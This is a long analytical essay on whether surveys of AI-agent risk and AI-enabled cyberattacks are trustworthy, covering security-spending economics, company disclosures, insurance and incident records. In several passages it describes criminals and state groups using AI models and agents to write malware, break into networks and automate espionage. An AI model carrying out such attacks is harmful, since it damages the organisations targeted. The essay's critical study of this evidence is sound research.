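The two figures are hard to compare. The 97% is a share of respondents, not a probability. Arkose's definition of "material" covered financial loss, customer impact, operational disruption and regulatory exposure, whether the cause was an attacker or the company's own agent, so an agent that sent a few hundred customers the wrong bill might qualify. Arkose Labs (2026) changed "material" to "large-scale" in the headline of its press release, which makes the 6% share seem like much stronger evidence of negligence.

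The 6% figure is also self-reported, and one in ten organisations didn't track this spending separately. Login controls and network monitoring protect against agents as well as people, but a company may count them under another heading. Many companies set budgets months ahead, so a figure from February may reflect what they believed the previous autumn.

### How much should a worried company spend?

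In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend on protecting information. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains it for practitioners. Let *v* be the probability of a breach under current conditions, *L* the loss from a breach, and *z* the extra amount the company spends on security. Spending lowers the probability to *S*(*z*, *v*), and each additional dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company wants to minimise its total expected cost:

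*S*(*z*, *v*) × *L* + *z*

It should therefore keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. For two broad classes of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds *vL*/e, or about 37% of the expected loss.

Suppose a company with a security budget of $5 million sees a 97% chance of an incident that would cost it $1 million. Its expected loss is $970,000, and the most it should spend is about $357,000. Spending 6% of its budget, or $300,000, would already be close to that limit, so its spending may not contradict its estimate of the risk.

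The answer depends on the size of the loss. Arkose cites an average cost of more than $4.5 million for a data breach, which would raise the limit to about $1.6 million and make $300,000 look low. But a large organisation may have a security budget of $50 million, and 6% of that is $3 million, which is above even the higher limit. Arkose didn't publish respondents' budgets or the losses they expected, so its figures can't show that anyone was insincere.

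The best amount may also be below the limit, because it depends on how much spending reduces the probability of a breach. In one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, spending *z* divides that probability by 1 + *z*/*h*, where *h* is the cost of halving the probability. The table applies this formula to a company that estimates its chance of a loss at 97%.

| Cost of halving the probability | Best spending if the loss is $1 million | Best spending if the loss is $4.5 million |
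|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $211,000 | $561,000 |
| $1 million | $0 | $1.09 million |
| $5 million | $0 | $0 |

A company can be almost certain that it will lose $4.5 million and still be right to spend nothing on defences, if the available ones are too expensive or work too badly. This may well apply to AI agents, since defenders are still working out how to control them. Gordon and Loeb also found that the best amount to spend doesn't always rise with the probability of a breach. A company may do better to spend more on protecting a moderately vulnerable database than a highly vulnerable one.

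The 37% limit has exceptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that satisfy the model's conditions but in which the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raised this to close to 100%. This can happen when protection improves almost in proportion to spending until the risk is gone, so stopping halfway makes little sense. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also chooses how much to invest, and finds that a defender may sensibly spend as much as the whole potential loss.

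*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains that the limit applies to spending beyond existing protection. If respondents saw a high risk even after the 6% they were already spending, the useful comparison is with the extra spending they planned. Arkose doesn't report that figure, although 57% of organisations had no formal controls for governing agents and 88% expected to have defined or advanced ones within three years.

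The original model also counts only the company's own losses. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarises an extension by Gordon and colleagues that includes harm to others, which raises the optimal spending for society by up to 37% of that expected harm. If the $1 million incident would also cost customers $3 million, the upper limit on optimal spending for society is about $1.43 million, four times the limit based on the company's losses alone. A company that ignores its customers' losses could therefore spend far too little even if it fully believes that an incident is coming.

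### Warnings in company filings

Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks to investors and can be held liable for misleading statements. According to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, the share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. Disclosure also rose among smaller companies. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which covers more than 30,000 annual filings, reports a rise from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024.

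Most of these warnings contain little detail. For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from UK listed companies. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% did so in a way that Jaworski and Sutton considered substantive, which required a specific mechanism and concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A report would qualify if it said the company had set aside £5 million to bring three named systems into line with a law by a fixed date, but not if it said only that AI regulation "may affect our compliance obligations".

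Jaworski and Sutton suggest that companies may be vague because they lack the expertise to say more, want to show regulators that they are aware of the risk, or fear that details will expose them to lawsuits. Lawyers have good reason to add a warning even if nobody at the company is worried, because adding a sentence takes little effort and leaving it out could be expensive. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of these sections "inherently defensive". A filing is therefore closer to a survey answer than to spending, although the company has more to lose if it makes a false statement.

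Cybersecurity provides a precedent. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which companies that disclosed cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. After the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance in 2011, companies began to disclose these risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, so a disclosure became weaker evidence of a future breach.

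Allmendinger and colleagues tested companies' warnings about AI by matching 1,901 incidents to the filings of the companies involved. For 67% of system failures, in which an AI system made an error, broke down or came under attack, the company had disclosed that type of risk by its next regular filing. Companies had done so for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. Chance doesn't explain the difference. When the team randomly reshuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, companies appeared to have warned in advance of 29% of the harms to society, compared with 1% in the actual data.

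This pattern makes sense if companies disclose what might cost them money. A crash involving a driver-assistance system leads to lawsuits, while a search engine that takes readers away from independent newspapers may cost its owner nothing. Amazon had warned of the relevant type of risk in only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because a single incident is too small to matter to investors in such a large company. We therefore can't treat a company's silence as evidence that its staff see no danger.

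Companies are even less forthcoming about harm that has already happened. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, followed 307 publicly reported AI incidents at 21 US-listed companies and found that the companies specifically disclosed only four within a year. For 278 of the 307, the companies used general language about AI risk. The few incidents they discussed in substance tended to involve legal proceedings or large sums, such as about $304 million at the property company Zillow.

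### What insurers refuse to cover

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so their decisions might seem more trustworthy than a manager's answers. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that one of them removes bodily injury, property damage and other harms from a company's general liability cover. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley has written its own exclusion, labelled "absolute".

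Insurers may not be using the AI exclusions available to them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026) reported that it might stay unclear how widely the exclusions were used at least until policies came up for renewal. Verisk's Joe Lam said that insurers were asking about the new wording more often, but that any new exclusion tends to attract a lot of interest. Their interest is therefore weak evidence that they expect unusually large losses from AI.

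Even widespread exclusions would be ambiguous evidence about what insurers believe. Older policies often didn't mention AI, which left insurers and customers unsure what was covered, and the law firm Fenwick describes the exclusions as part of an effort to remove this uncertainty. An insurer might also exclude a risk because it has too little data to set a price, or because one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once, even if it thinks any particular customer is unlikely to suffer a loss. And Jones Day notes that cyber or property insurance may cover some of the same losses, so an exclusion from one policy doesn't make AI uninsurable.

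Prices would be more informative. If an insurer sells $1 million of cover against incidents caused by AI agents for $50,000 a year, it presumably expects to pay out less than $50,000 on average, so it puts the chance of a full claim below 5%. That would be hard to reconcile with a 97% chance of the same event. But companies mostly negotiate commercial premiums in private, and one premium usually covers many risks, so a separate price for AI risk is hard to find. Even a known price would depend partly on competition between insurers and the size of the deductible.

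### Deploying agents anyway

Companies also continue to deploy technology they call dangerous. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) summarises a survey, supported by the security company Rubrik, of 804 senior decision-makers. The survey found that 90% were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. 98% said that their organisation had experienced a disruptive incident involving an agent, and nine in ten expected more whatever safeguards they put in place.

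Such companies may expect to gain more than they lose. If an agent saves $2 million a year and has a 97% chance of causing a $1 million loss, deploying it is still worth $1.03 million on average. Competition can add to the pressure to deploy, because a company that waits for better safeguards may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. All of them might therefore prefer a slower pace without any of them wanting to slow down alone. Arkose's chief operating officer, Frank Teruel, says companies deployed agents before fully considering security partly to keep up with competitors.

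Everyone in the Economist Enterprise survey worked at an organisation that already ran AI agents. The survey therefore excluded companies that had decided against agents because of the risk, although that decision would have been the clearest sign of sincere concern.

The 98% suggests that many of these incidents were minor. Jaworski and Sutton found that only four of 9,821 reports described a specific incident caused by AI. Many of the 9,821 predate AI agents, and companies have reasons to keep quiet, but serious losses at nearly every large company would be hard to hide from shareholders.

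For AI researchers, the closest equivalent to a security budget is the work they choose to do. Over half of the researchers who saw Stuart Russell's argument in the 2023 survey considered the problem very important. Safety is still a small part of AI research, so most of these people must work on something else. The share depends on what counts as safety research, since a method for making image recognition harder to fool could be either that or ordinary engineering.

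Low effort on safety research is poor evidence that researchers don't believe their answers. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 5% chance of human extinction from AI and could reduce that risk by a millionth of its size by switching to safety research. With 8 billion people alive, the switch would save 400 lives on average, but it would lower the researcher's own chance of dying by only 1 in 20 million. A purely self-interested researcher would not give up much salary for that. Even an altruistic researcher needs a job, a funder and an idea worth pursuing. More funding could also draw in people who don't particularly fear AI, so growth in safety research wouldn't prove that concern had increased.

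### When conduct is the better evidence

A person's conduct is the strongest evidence of what they believe when they would bear the loss, control the money and have a remedy that works. If a $100,000 fix would certainly prevent a $1 million loss, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 10%. A business owner who says the chance is 97% and refuses the fix probably doesn't believe that number.

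The same refusal by a large company is harder to interpret, because the person who answers the survey often doesn't set the budget. In Arkose's poll, 76% said their top executives were not deeply involved in decisions about the security of AI agents or lacked a strong understanding of the risks. If a fraud manager sincerely expects an incident, asks for money and is turned down, the budget reflects the executives' priorities rather than the manager's belief.

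Companies can also do more than their beliefs justify. They may buy a security product because an auditor, regulator or large customer requires it, or because a manager wants to avoid blame if something goes wrong. So a rising AI security budget does not prove that the people approving it expect more attacks.

Surveys have an advantage for harms to people outside a company. The company has little financial reason to spend money on such harms or mention them to investors, but an employee may describe them in an anonymous questionnaire. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how many employees foresaw harms to society from the 2% of those harms that appeared in company filings.

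Even when respondents' actions prove that they believe their answers, the answers may still be wrong. A company that spends $3 million on protection against AI agents may have taken its estimate of the danger from the vendor that sold the protection.

### Making an answer costly

A pollster can give respondents a reason to be honest by attaching money to their answers, for example through a bet. Suppose a contract pays $100 if a respondent's company records an incident that meets agreed criteria within a year. Someone who cares only about the average payoff and believes the chance is 97% should be willing to pay up to $97 for the contract. If the same person won't pay more than $40, the 97% was probably an exaggeration.

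Bets have drawbacks, especially when the respondent can influence the result. A security chief who stands to gain from an incident has a reason to let one happen, or to record a doubtful case as an incident. People may also refuse a fair bet because they dislike gambling, or accept a bad one because the payout would offset some of their losses from an incident.

Scored forecasts don't require anyone to take the other side of the bet. A pollster could pay each respondent $100 × (1 − Brier score), which always gives the honest answer the highest expected payment. Someone who believes the chance is 40% would expect to earn $76 by saying so, but only about $44 by claiming 97%. Questions about a whole industry would work better than questions about the respondent's own company, because no single respondent could do much to change the outcome.

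Neither method works well for human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect. A sceptic could instead pay a worried researcher $100 today in return for a promise of $300 if humanity still exists in ten years. But the researcher might accept only because $100 now is useful, and the sceptic might refuse because ordinary investments could earn as much with less trouble.

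## Can practitioners tell when AI was used in an attack?

Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and survey respondents can only report what they noticed. This limits how far surveys about the past year can be trusted, although they should be easier to trust than forecasts because the attacks have already happened. Companies still publish such surveys, and many readers treat the answers as incident data.

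The consulting firm EY surveyed 500 US security leaders between 9 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. All were directors or above at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to EY's *AI in cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 48% said that at least a quarter "were AI-enabled in the past year". The sentence omits the noun, presumably "attacks", so readers can't tell whether attempts the company blocked would count. EY doesn't publish the question or define "AI-enabled".

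EY also gave each of twelve industries equal weight, so 30 leaders in private equity counted for as much as 50 in healthcare. The 48% therefore doesn't reflect the industries' actual sizes. EY reports a margin of error of four percentage points, which assumes a random sample, but doesn't explain how it found the respondents.

IBM and the security company Palo Alto Networks surveyed 1,000 executives in 17 countries at about the same time. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Elusive threats, elastic defense*, 67% said an AI-enabled attack had targeted their organisation in the past year. The two companies sell security services together and advertise them at the front of the report. The respondents included 400 chief executives and chief operating, financial and risk officers, whose answers were probably second-hand.

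The report also doesn't consistently distinguish attacks from successful attacks. It states on one page that 61% of leaders say their organisation's AI models, assets or data "have been compromised", but on another that 61% of organisations have seen them "attacked". Boston Consulting Group's *AI cyber threats outpacing defense capabilities* (2025) words a similar result more cautiously, reporting that 60% of companies "may have faced" AI-enabled attacks in the past year.

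### What the victim can see

Someone who receives a phishing email has little evidence of how it was written except the text itself. Bad grammar used to be a common sign of phishing, but a phishing email with good grammar could have been written by a language model or a fluent criminal, or copied from a real bank. Software for detecting AI-written text makes mistakes, especially with short messages, and a criminal can edit the text to avoid detection.

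Similarly, defenders can work out what a piece of malware does, but this rarely reveals who or what wrote it. Converting source code into a program that runs usually strips out the comments and many of the names that might hint at an AI author.

AI also mostly helps attackers do familiar things. For its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the telecoms company Verizon worked with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to study how attackers had misused Claude. In the median case, the attacker wanted help with a technique that at least 55 known pieces of malware or hacking tools already used. Fewer than 2.5% of cases involved a technique with one known example or none.

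Even an attack that AI carries out largely on its own can look ordinary. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a spying campaign in which Claude ran open-source tools that security testers also use. A victim's logs might record the tools' activity but not what was operating them. Verizon's team similarly questioned whether attackers' use of AI would even be "notable or visible from an organization's perspective".

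Some attacks leave evidence of AI use. Malware that contacts a language model while running may contain the instructions it sends. A victim who records a deepfake video call can give the recording to a specialist.

Other people are often better placed than the victim to tell whether an attacker used AI. A model provider can see that a user asked for help with malware, though it may never learn whether the attack worked. Investigators who gain access to an attacker's server may find prompts and chat logs, and police can seize computers and question suspects. But each of them sees only a small share of attacks, and an investigation can take months, far longer than the few seconds a manager has to answer a survey question.

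A manager who can't tell whether AI was used in an attack will probably answer from a general impression of how common AI attacks are. A manager who has read that AI now writes most phishing emails, for example, may assume that it wrote many of the ones their company received. That answer repeats the news and adds no independent evidence. The 73% of Darktrace's respondents who reported a significant impact from AI-powered threats could have answered in the same way. A pollster could reduce the problem by offering "can't tell" as an answer and asking those who say yes what evidence they have, such as an investigator's finding, a label in a security product or a hunch.

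### How one answer can add $900 million

In a survey of 1,000 people, one false answer can change a percentage by only 0.1 points, but it can change an estimate of money lost by any amount. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) explains how one or two people's answers can make up most of a national estimate.

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 of a country's 200,000 companies how much they lost to AI-enabled fraud. Nothing was lost by 980 of them, 19 lost $10,000 each, and one lost $500,000 but types an extra zero and reports $5 million. To estimate the national loss, the pollster multiplies the total reported loss by 200.

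| What the last company reports | Estimated national loss |
|---|---|
| $10,000, like the other victims | $40 million |
| $500,000, its true loss | $138 million |
| $5 million, with the extra zero | $1.04 billion |

The typing error adds $900 million to the estimate, while the other 19 victims would lower it by only $38 million if they all wrongly reported zero. Victims can't report losses below zero but can exaggerate them without limit, so large errors tend to push the estimate up. The table's middle row is also unreliable, because most of the $138 million comes from a single company that another random sample would probably have missed.

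Such errors have occurred in real surveys. In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft and discarded two of the answers. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion. One respondent had reported the theft of $999,999 of intellectual property as identity theft.

Victims may also be more willing to respond than non-victims. Suppose 2% of companies have suffered an AI-enabled fraud, and half of the victims respond but only 10% of the others do. Victims would then make up 9.3% of the sample, more than four times their true share. Florêncio and Herley suspect that this happened in a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, which found a victimization rate ten times higher than estimates that didn't rely on surveys.

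They advise readers to disregard any loss estimate published without a median or some other measure of how concentrated the losses are. In the invented example, the median loss among victims is $10,000 in all three rows, while the mean in the last row is about $260,000. A gap that large suggests that very few answers determine the total.

IBM (2026) reported in July that AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, about $1 million more than breaches in general. The study covered 602 breached organisations, and one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled. If each organisation had one breach, at most about 150 were AI-enabled, and two that each cost $75 million more than usual would create the gap. IBM's announcement doesn't include a median, which would help to rule this out. The gap could also arise because companies investigate expensive breaches more thoroughly and are therefore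 more likely to discover that the attacker used AI.

### Who keeps records of attacks?

Several organisations keep records that could serve as a check on surveys, but each has its own gaps.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether to accept it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify AI incidents in the news. Both miss attacks that no journalist hears about, which probably include most phishing. Their counts can rise even if attacks don't, because the press becomes more interested in AI or more people submit reports. Neither can show what share of attacks involve AI, because they don't collect attacks without it.

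Verizon's 2026 report covers attacks of every kind. It analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, using records from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, insurers and police. The report includes an attack only if it did some damage, someone noticed it, and a contributor knows enough about it. It excludes attacks that harmed only individuals, so most consumer fraud is missing. The number of breaches was the highest in any edition, but a new contributor or a stricter reporting law could raise the total even if crime hadn't increased.

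Verizon also excludes unknown details when it calculates percentages. This rule is reasonable, but applying it to AI use would be risky. Suppose investigators checked 200 of 22,000 breaches for AI use and found it in 100. Verizon's rule would give a share of 50%, although investigators had confirmed AI use in fewer than 0.5% of all breaches. They would probably have checked the breaches that seemed most likely to involve AI, so 50% could be far too high for the rest.

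Journalists have nonetheless taken a figure for AI attacks from Verizon's report. The company found that 31% of breaches began when attackers exploited a software flaw, with or without AI. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), said that 31% of breaches started this way "in an AI world". Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026), published the same day, presented the finding as one about AI-related breaches. Three days later, the headline of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's cyber response team, ThaiCERT, attributed 31% of recent breaches to AI-assisted attacks.

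Police records depend on what victims say. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, is the first edition with a section on AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports totals of 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, the FBI applied the AI label only if the person complaining had mentioned AI, and it acknowledges that many victims don't realise AI was involved. The count could therefore rise next year just because more people have heard of voice cloning.

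These losses are also unverified, but the FBI adds up complaints instead of scaling up a sample, so a loss exaggerated by $50,000 raises the total by $50,000. In a survey of 1,000 people meant to represent 200 million, the same exaggeration would add $10 billion to the estimate.

AI companies have the most direct evidence, because they can see what attackers ask for. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 560 had used Claude to develop malware. The 832 are only some of the accounts Anthropic banned, chosen because they had enough detail to classify the attackers' methods. The study also can't cover people who used a competitor's model or ran an open one on their own computers.

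Anthropic scored how dangerous each account was, and the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Verizon analysed 793 accounts from a slightly shorter period and reports that fewer than 1% were high or critical risk, so most of the change was probably from low to medium risk. The number of bans could also rise without an increase in harm if Anthropic gained customers or caught people sooner.

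Anthropic and the FBI's complaint centre both contribute to Verizon's report, so agreement between the three isn't independent confirmation.

### Comparing the surveys with the records

The published figures range from 2% to 67%, but they are shares of different things.

| Source | What the figure measures | Figure | Who judged that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Institute for Business Value | Executives reporting an AI-enabled attack on their organisation | 67% | The executive |
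| BCG | Companies that may have faced one | 60% | The company |
| EY | Security leaders who said at least a quarter were AI-enabled | 48% | The security leader |
| IBM | Malicious breaches that were AI-enabled | 25% | The breached organisation |
| FBI | Complaints labelled as involving AI | 2.2% | The person complaining |

The 67% could be accurate even if AI-enabled attacks were rare. If a share *q* of attacks are AI-enabled and a company faces *n* independent attacks, the chance that at least one is AI-enabled is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 1% and *n* at 110, this is 67%. The surveyed companies had average revenue of about $17 billion, and companies that large probably receive far more than 110 phishing emails a year. If respondents had counted every attempt and could recognise AI, the figure should have been close to 100%. The third who didn't report an AI-enabled attack must have missed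 some or used a stricter definition.

EY's result is a stronger claim because it concerns the share of attacks. It seems consistent with IBM's 25%, but IBM's figure also depends on what companies could tell about attacks on themselves, so both figures could reflect the same impressions. IBM's figure has risen quickly from about one in six breaches in the previous edition, according to CIO Dive's summary. Attackers have probably used AI more, but victims may also have become quicker to suspect it.

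The FBI's 2.2% is compatible with EY's figure. If AI had played a part in a quarter of the million or so complaints, about nine in ten of those victims would have failed to notice or mention it, which is plausible for well-written messages. The FBI's count is closer to a minimum, though some victims may blame AI for a fraud that a person carried out unaided. The FBI's figure also covers complaints, such as undelivered purchases, that have little to do with attacks on companies.

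The number of successful attacks may be more informative than guesses about the attacker's tools. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in methods that attackers asked Claude to help with. Yet Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that phishing was involved in 16% of breaches, the same as a year earlier. Verizon's team suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. This evidence is limited because phishing's share can stay constant while the number of attacks of every kind grows, and because the data stop in October 2025.

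Investigators could produce a better estimate by examining a random sample of breaches and recording "undetermined" where they can't tell. If they found evidence of AI use in 60 of 400 breaches, ruled it out in 40 and couldn't decide on the other 300, the share that involved AI would lie between 15% and 90%. Model providers could narrow that range by checking whether any of the undetermined attacks matched the activity of accounts they had banned.

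## How did past predictions of AI attacks and misinformation turn out?

Incident records can't show what share of attacks involve AI, but one confirmed case may be enough to settle a prediction that such an attack will happen by a certain date. Practitioners have made predictions like this in several polls, and most of the deadlines have passed.

### What security professionals expected in 2017

In July 2017, the security company Cylance polled 100 people at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. Cylance's *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017) reports that 62% saw a "high possibility that AI could be used by hackers for offensive purposes". The time frame for this prediction, the next twelve months, appears only in the headings and a chart title.

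A claim that something could happen is very hard to disprove. Even if no hacker had used AI by July 2018, the possibility might still have been high. The line under Cylance's own headline changed "could" to "will", and so did SC Media's *Hackers will weaponize AI, survey says*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosec Pros* reported that most respondents expected AI attacks "against them", which is a much bolder prediction because criminals could use AI without ever attacking the 100 people in the poll.

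Cylance sold AI-based protection and argued that attackers' use of AI would increase the need for such products. It also surveyed only 100 people, so the margin of error would have been about ten percentage points even if it had picked them at random. AI doesn't seem to have been the respondents' main worry. When Cylance asked which attack concerned them most, 36% chose phishing and 33% chose attacks on critical infrastructure, and none of the five answers it reported was about AI.

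Whether the prediction came true depends on what respondents meant by "used". If they meant any use of machine learning by criminals, it may have come true before the poll began. If they meant attacks that AI made noticeably different, it was probably years too early. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* reported in February 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had not yet seen any particularly novel attack techniques resulting from AI.

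### Was an attack "credited to ChatGPT"?

BlackBerry, which bought Cylance in 2019, asked a better question in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It surveyed 1,500 IT and security decision-makers in North America, Australia and the UK. According to BlackBerry's *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT-Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent*, 51% predicted that a successful cyberattack would be "credited to ChatGPT" within a year, and 78% within two years. BlackBerry had a product to promote too, and the same article recommends AI-driven security software.

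The prediction specifies a product, a deadline and a successful attack, but not who must credit the attack to ChatGPT or how much of it ChatGPT must be responsible for.

On 20 November 2023, a company in Hangzhou, China, told police that ransomware had disabled its systems. The attackers demanded 20,000 Tether, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar. Police arrested four suspects within two weeks, and they admitted to writing the ransomware and improving it with ChatGPT's help. The South China Morning Post described the case as the first of its kind in China. State media reported it on 28 December, a few weeks before BlackBerry's one-year prediction period ended.

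The 51% were right if "credited to ChatGPT" means that the attackers said it helped them, but probably wrong if it means that the attack depended on ChatGPT. Global Times' *Criminal suspects using ChatGPT to blackmail arrested in E China's Hangzhou* (2023) reports that all four suspects had security qualifications and had worked for large internet companies, so they could probably have written ransomware without ChatGPT. The stricter interpretation fits press coverage of the poll, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *IT Leaders Reveal Cyber Fears Around ChatGPT*, which said security leaders expected ChatGPT to be "at the heart of" a successful attack.

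BlackBerry could have avoided the dispute with a rule such as "The prediction comes true if, by 31 January 2024, the police or the victim publicly state that attackers used ChatGPT to prepare an attack that disrupted an organisation's systems." The Hangzhou case would have met this rule.

Even if the outcome were clear, we could learn almost nothing about respondents' skill from the 51%. It wasn't a probability, but if we treat it as one, its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.24 if the attack happened and 0.26 if it didn't, against 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Treated the same way, the two-year figure of 78% scores 0.05 if the attack happened and 0.61 if it didn't, so it does well if the Hangzhou case counts as such an attack.

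BlackBerry also found that 71% of respondents believed states "may already" be using ChatGPT for malicious purposes. Infosecurity Magazine reported the stronger claim that respondents thought this was likely. Microsoft later disclosed that Salmon Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had used language models throughout 2023, so the suspicion was reasonable. But much of that use resembled ordinary web searches on subjects such as intelligence agencies and prominent people. The model refused when the group asked for code that might have been malicious.

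### From coding help to automated break-ins

In February 2024, OpenAI closed the accounts of five state-linked groups, including Salmon Typhoon. An Iranian group had used the models to generate phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. A Russian military intelligence group had used them to research satellite communications and radar. OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for such work. Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring.

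Attackers were relying on AI much more a year later. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in one month in early 2025. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for a way in, broke into networks, stole data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. The criminal still directed much of the operation.

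Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributed an espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work. The group targeted about 30 organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). By July 2026, journalists were reporting on JadePuffer, a ransomware operation in which an AI agent automated the entire attack, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites the case.

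These were individual cases, and evidence of a general increase came later. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers then issued security fixes at record rates, but that as of 22 September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

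On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency named ARTEX as the tool attracting the most attention. ARTEX was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC added that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that basic security would have stopped nearly everything it had seen.

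A rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't necessarily mean a rise in attacks overall, because some criminals may have switched to AI for break-ins they would otherwise have carried out by hand. These dates are when somebody noticed and reported AI use, so the first cases could be considerably older.

### Four predictions of an attack on US infrastructure

Black Hat's organisers surveyed attendees each year with help from Dark Reading. In four of these surveys, they asked whether a successful cyberattack on US critical infrastructure would occur within two years. The answers show how well security professionals predict attacks when asked the same question repeatedly, although the question wasn't about AI.

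Black Hat's *Portrait of an Imminent Cyberthreat* (2017) reports that 60% of 580 respondents agreed, 30% were neutral and 10% disagreed. Two-thirds of those who agreed did so only "somewhat". Black Hat's *Cyber Threats in Turbulent Times* (2020) gives the figures for the next three surveys. The share who agreed had risen to 87% by 2020.

Again, whether the predictions came true depends on how critical infrastructure is defined. In the 2017 report, it included government, finance and healthcare. By that standard, every prediction came true, since ransomware crippled the city governments of Atlanta in March 2018 and Baltimore in May 2019. But many people would picture something more like the attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, which caused "massive disruptions" to petrol distribution, according to Security Magazine's *Only 1 in 5 say critical infrastructure organizations should pay ransom*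 (2021). Black Hat encouraged this view in 2017 when its press release replaced "successful cyber attack" with "major breach".

The table treats each share as if it were a probability and scores it both ways.

| Survey | Expected an attack | Two years ended | Brier score if city ransomware counts | Brier score if only Colonial Pipeline counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 60% | June 2019 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
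| 2018 | 69% | Mid-2020 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 2019 | 77% | Mid-2021 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2020 | 87% | April 2022 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average | | | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Respondents did well under the broad definition, though the question was then probably too easy. They did only slightly better than chance under the narrow definition, and the 2019 prediction came true by that definition only a few weeks before its deadline.

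The share rose as the Colonial Pipeline attack approached, but that doesn't necessarily show foresight. The two-year periods overlap, so the same event made the last two predictions right. The 2020 survey also took place during the first COVID-19 lockdowns, when 94% of respondents thought the pandemic was increasing the threat to companies.

Black Hat (2021) later presented Colonial Pipeline and SolarWinds, a spying campaign that reached its victims through a software supplier, as events that bore out attendees' earlier warnings. But a prediction repeated every year has a good chance of coming true eventually. Suppose an attack on the scale of Colonial Pipeline has a 20% chance of happening in any given year. The chance of at least one within two years is 36%, so there will probably be none. Over the nearly five years that the surveys covered, the chance rises to about two in three.

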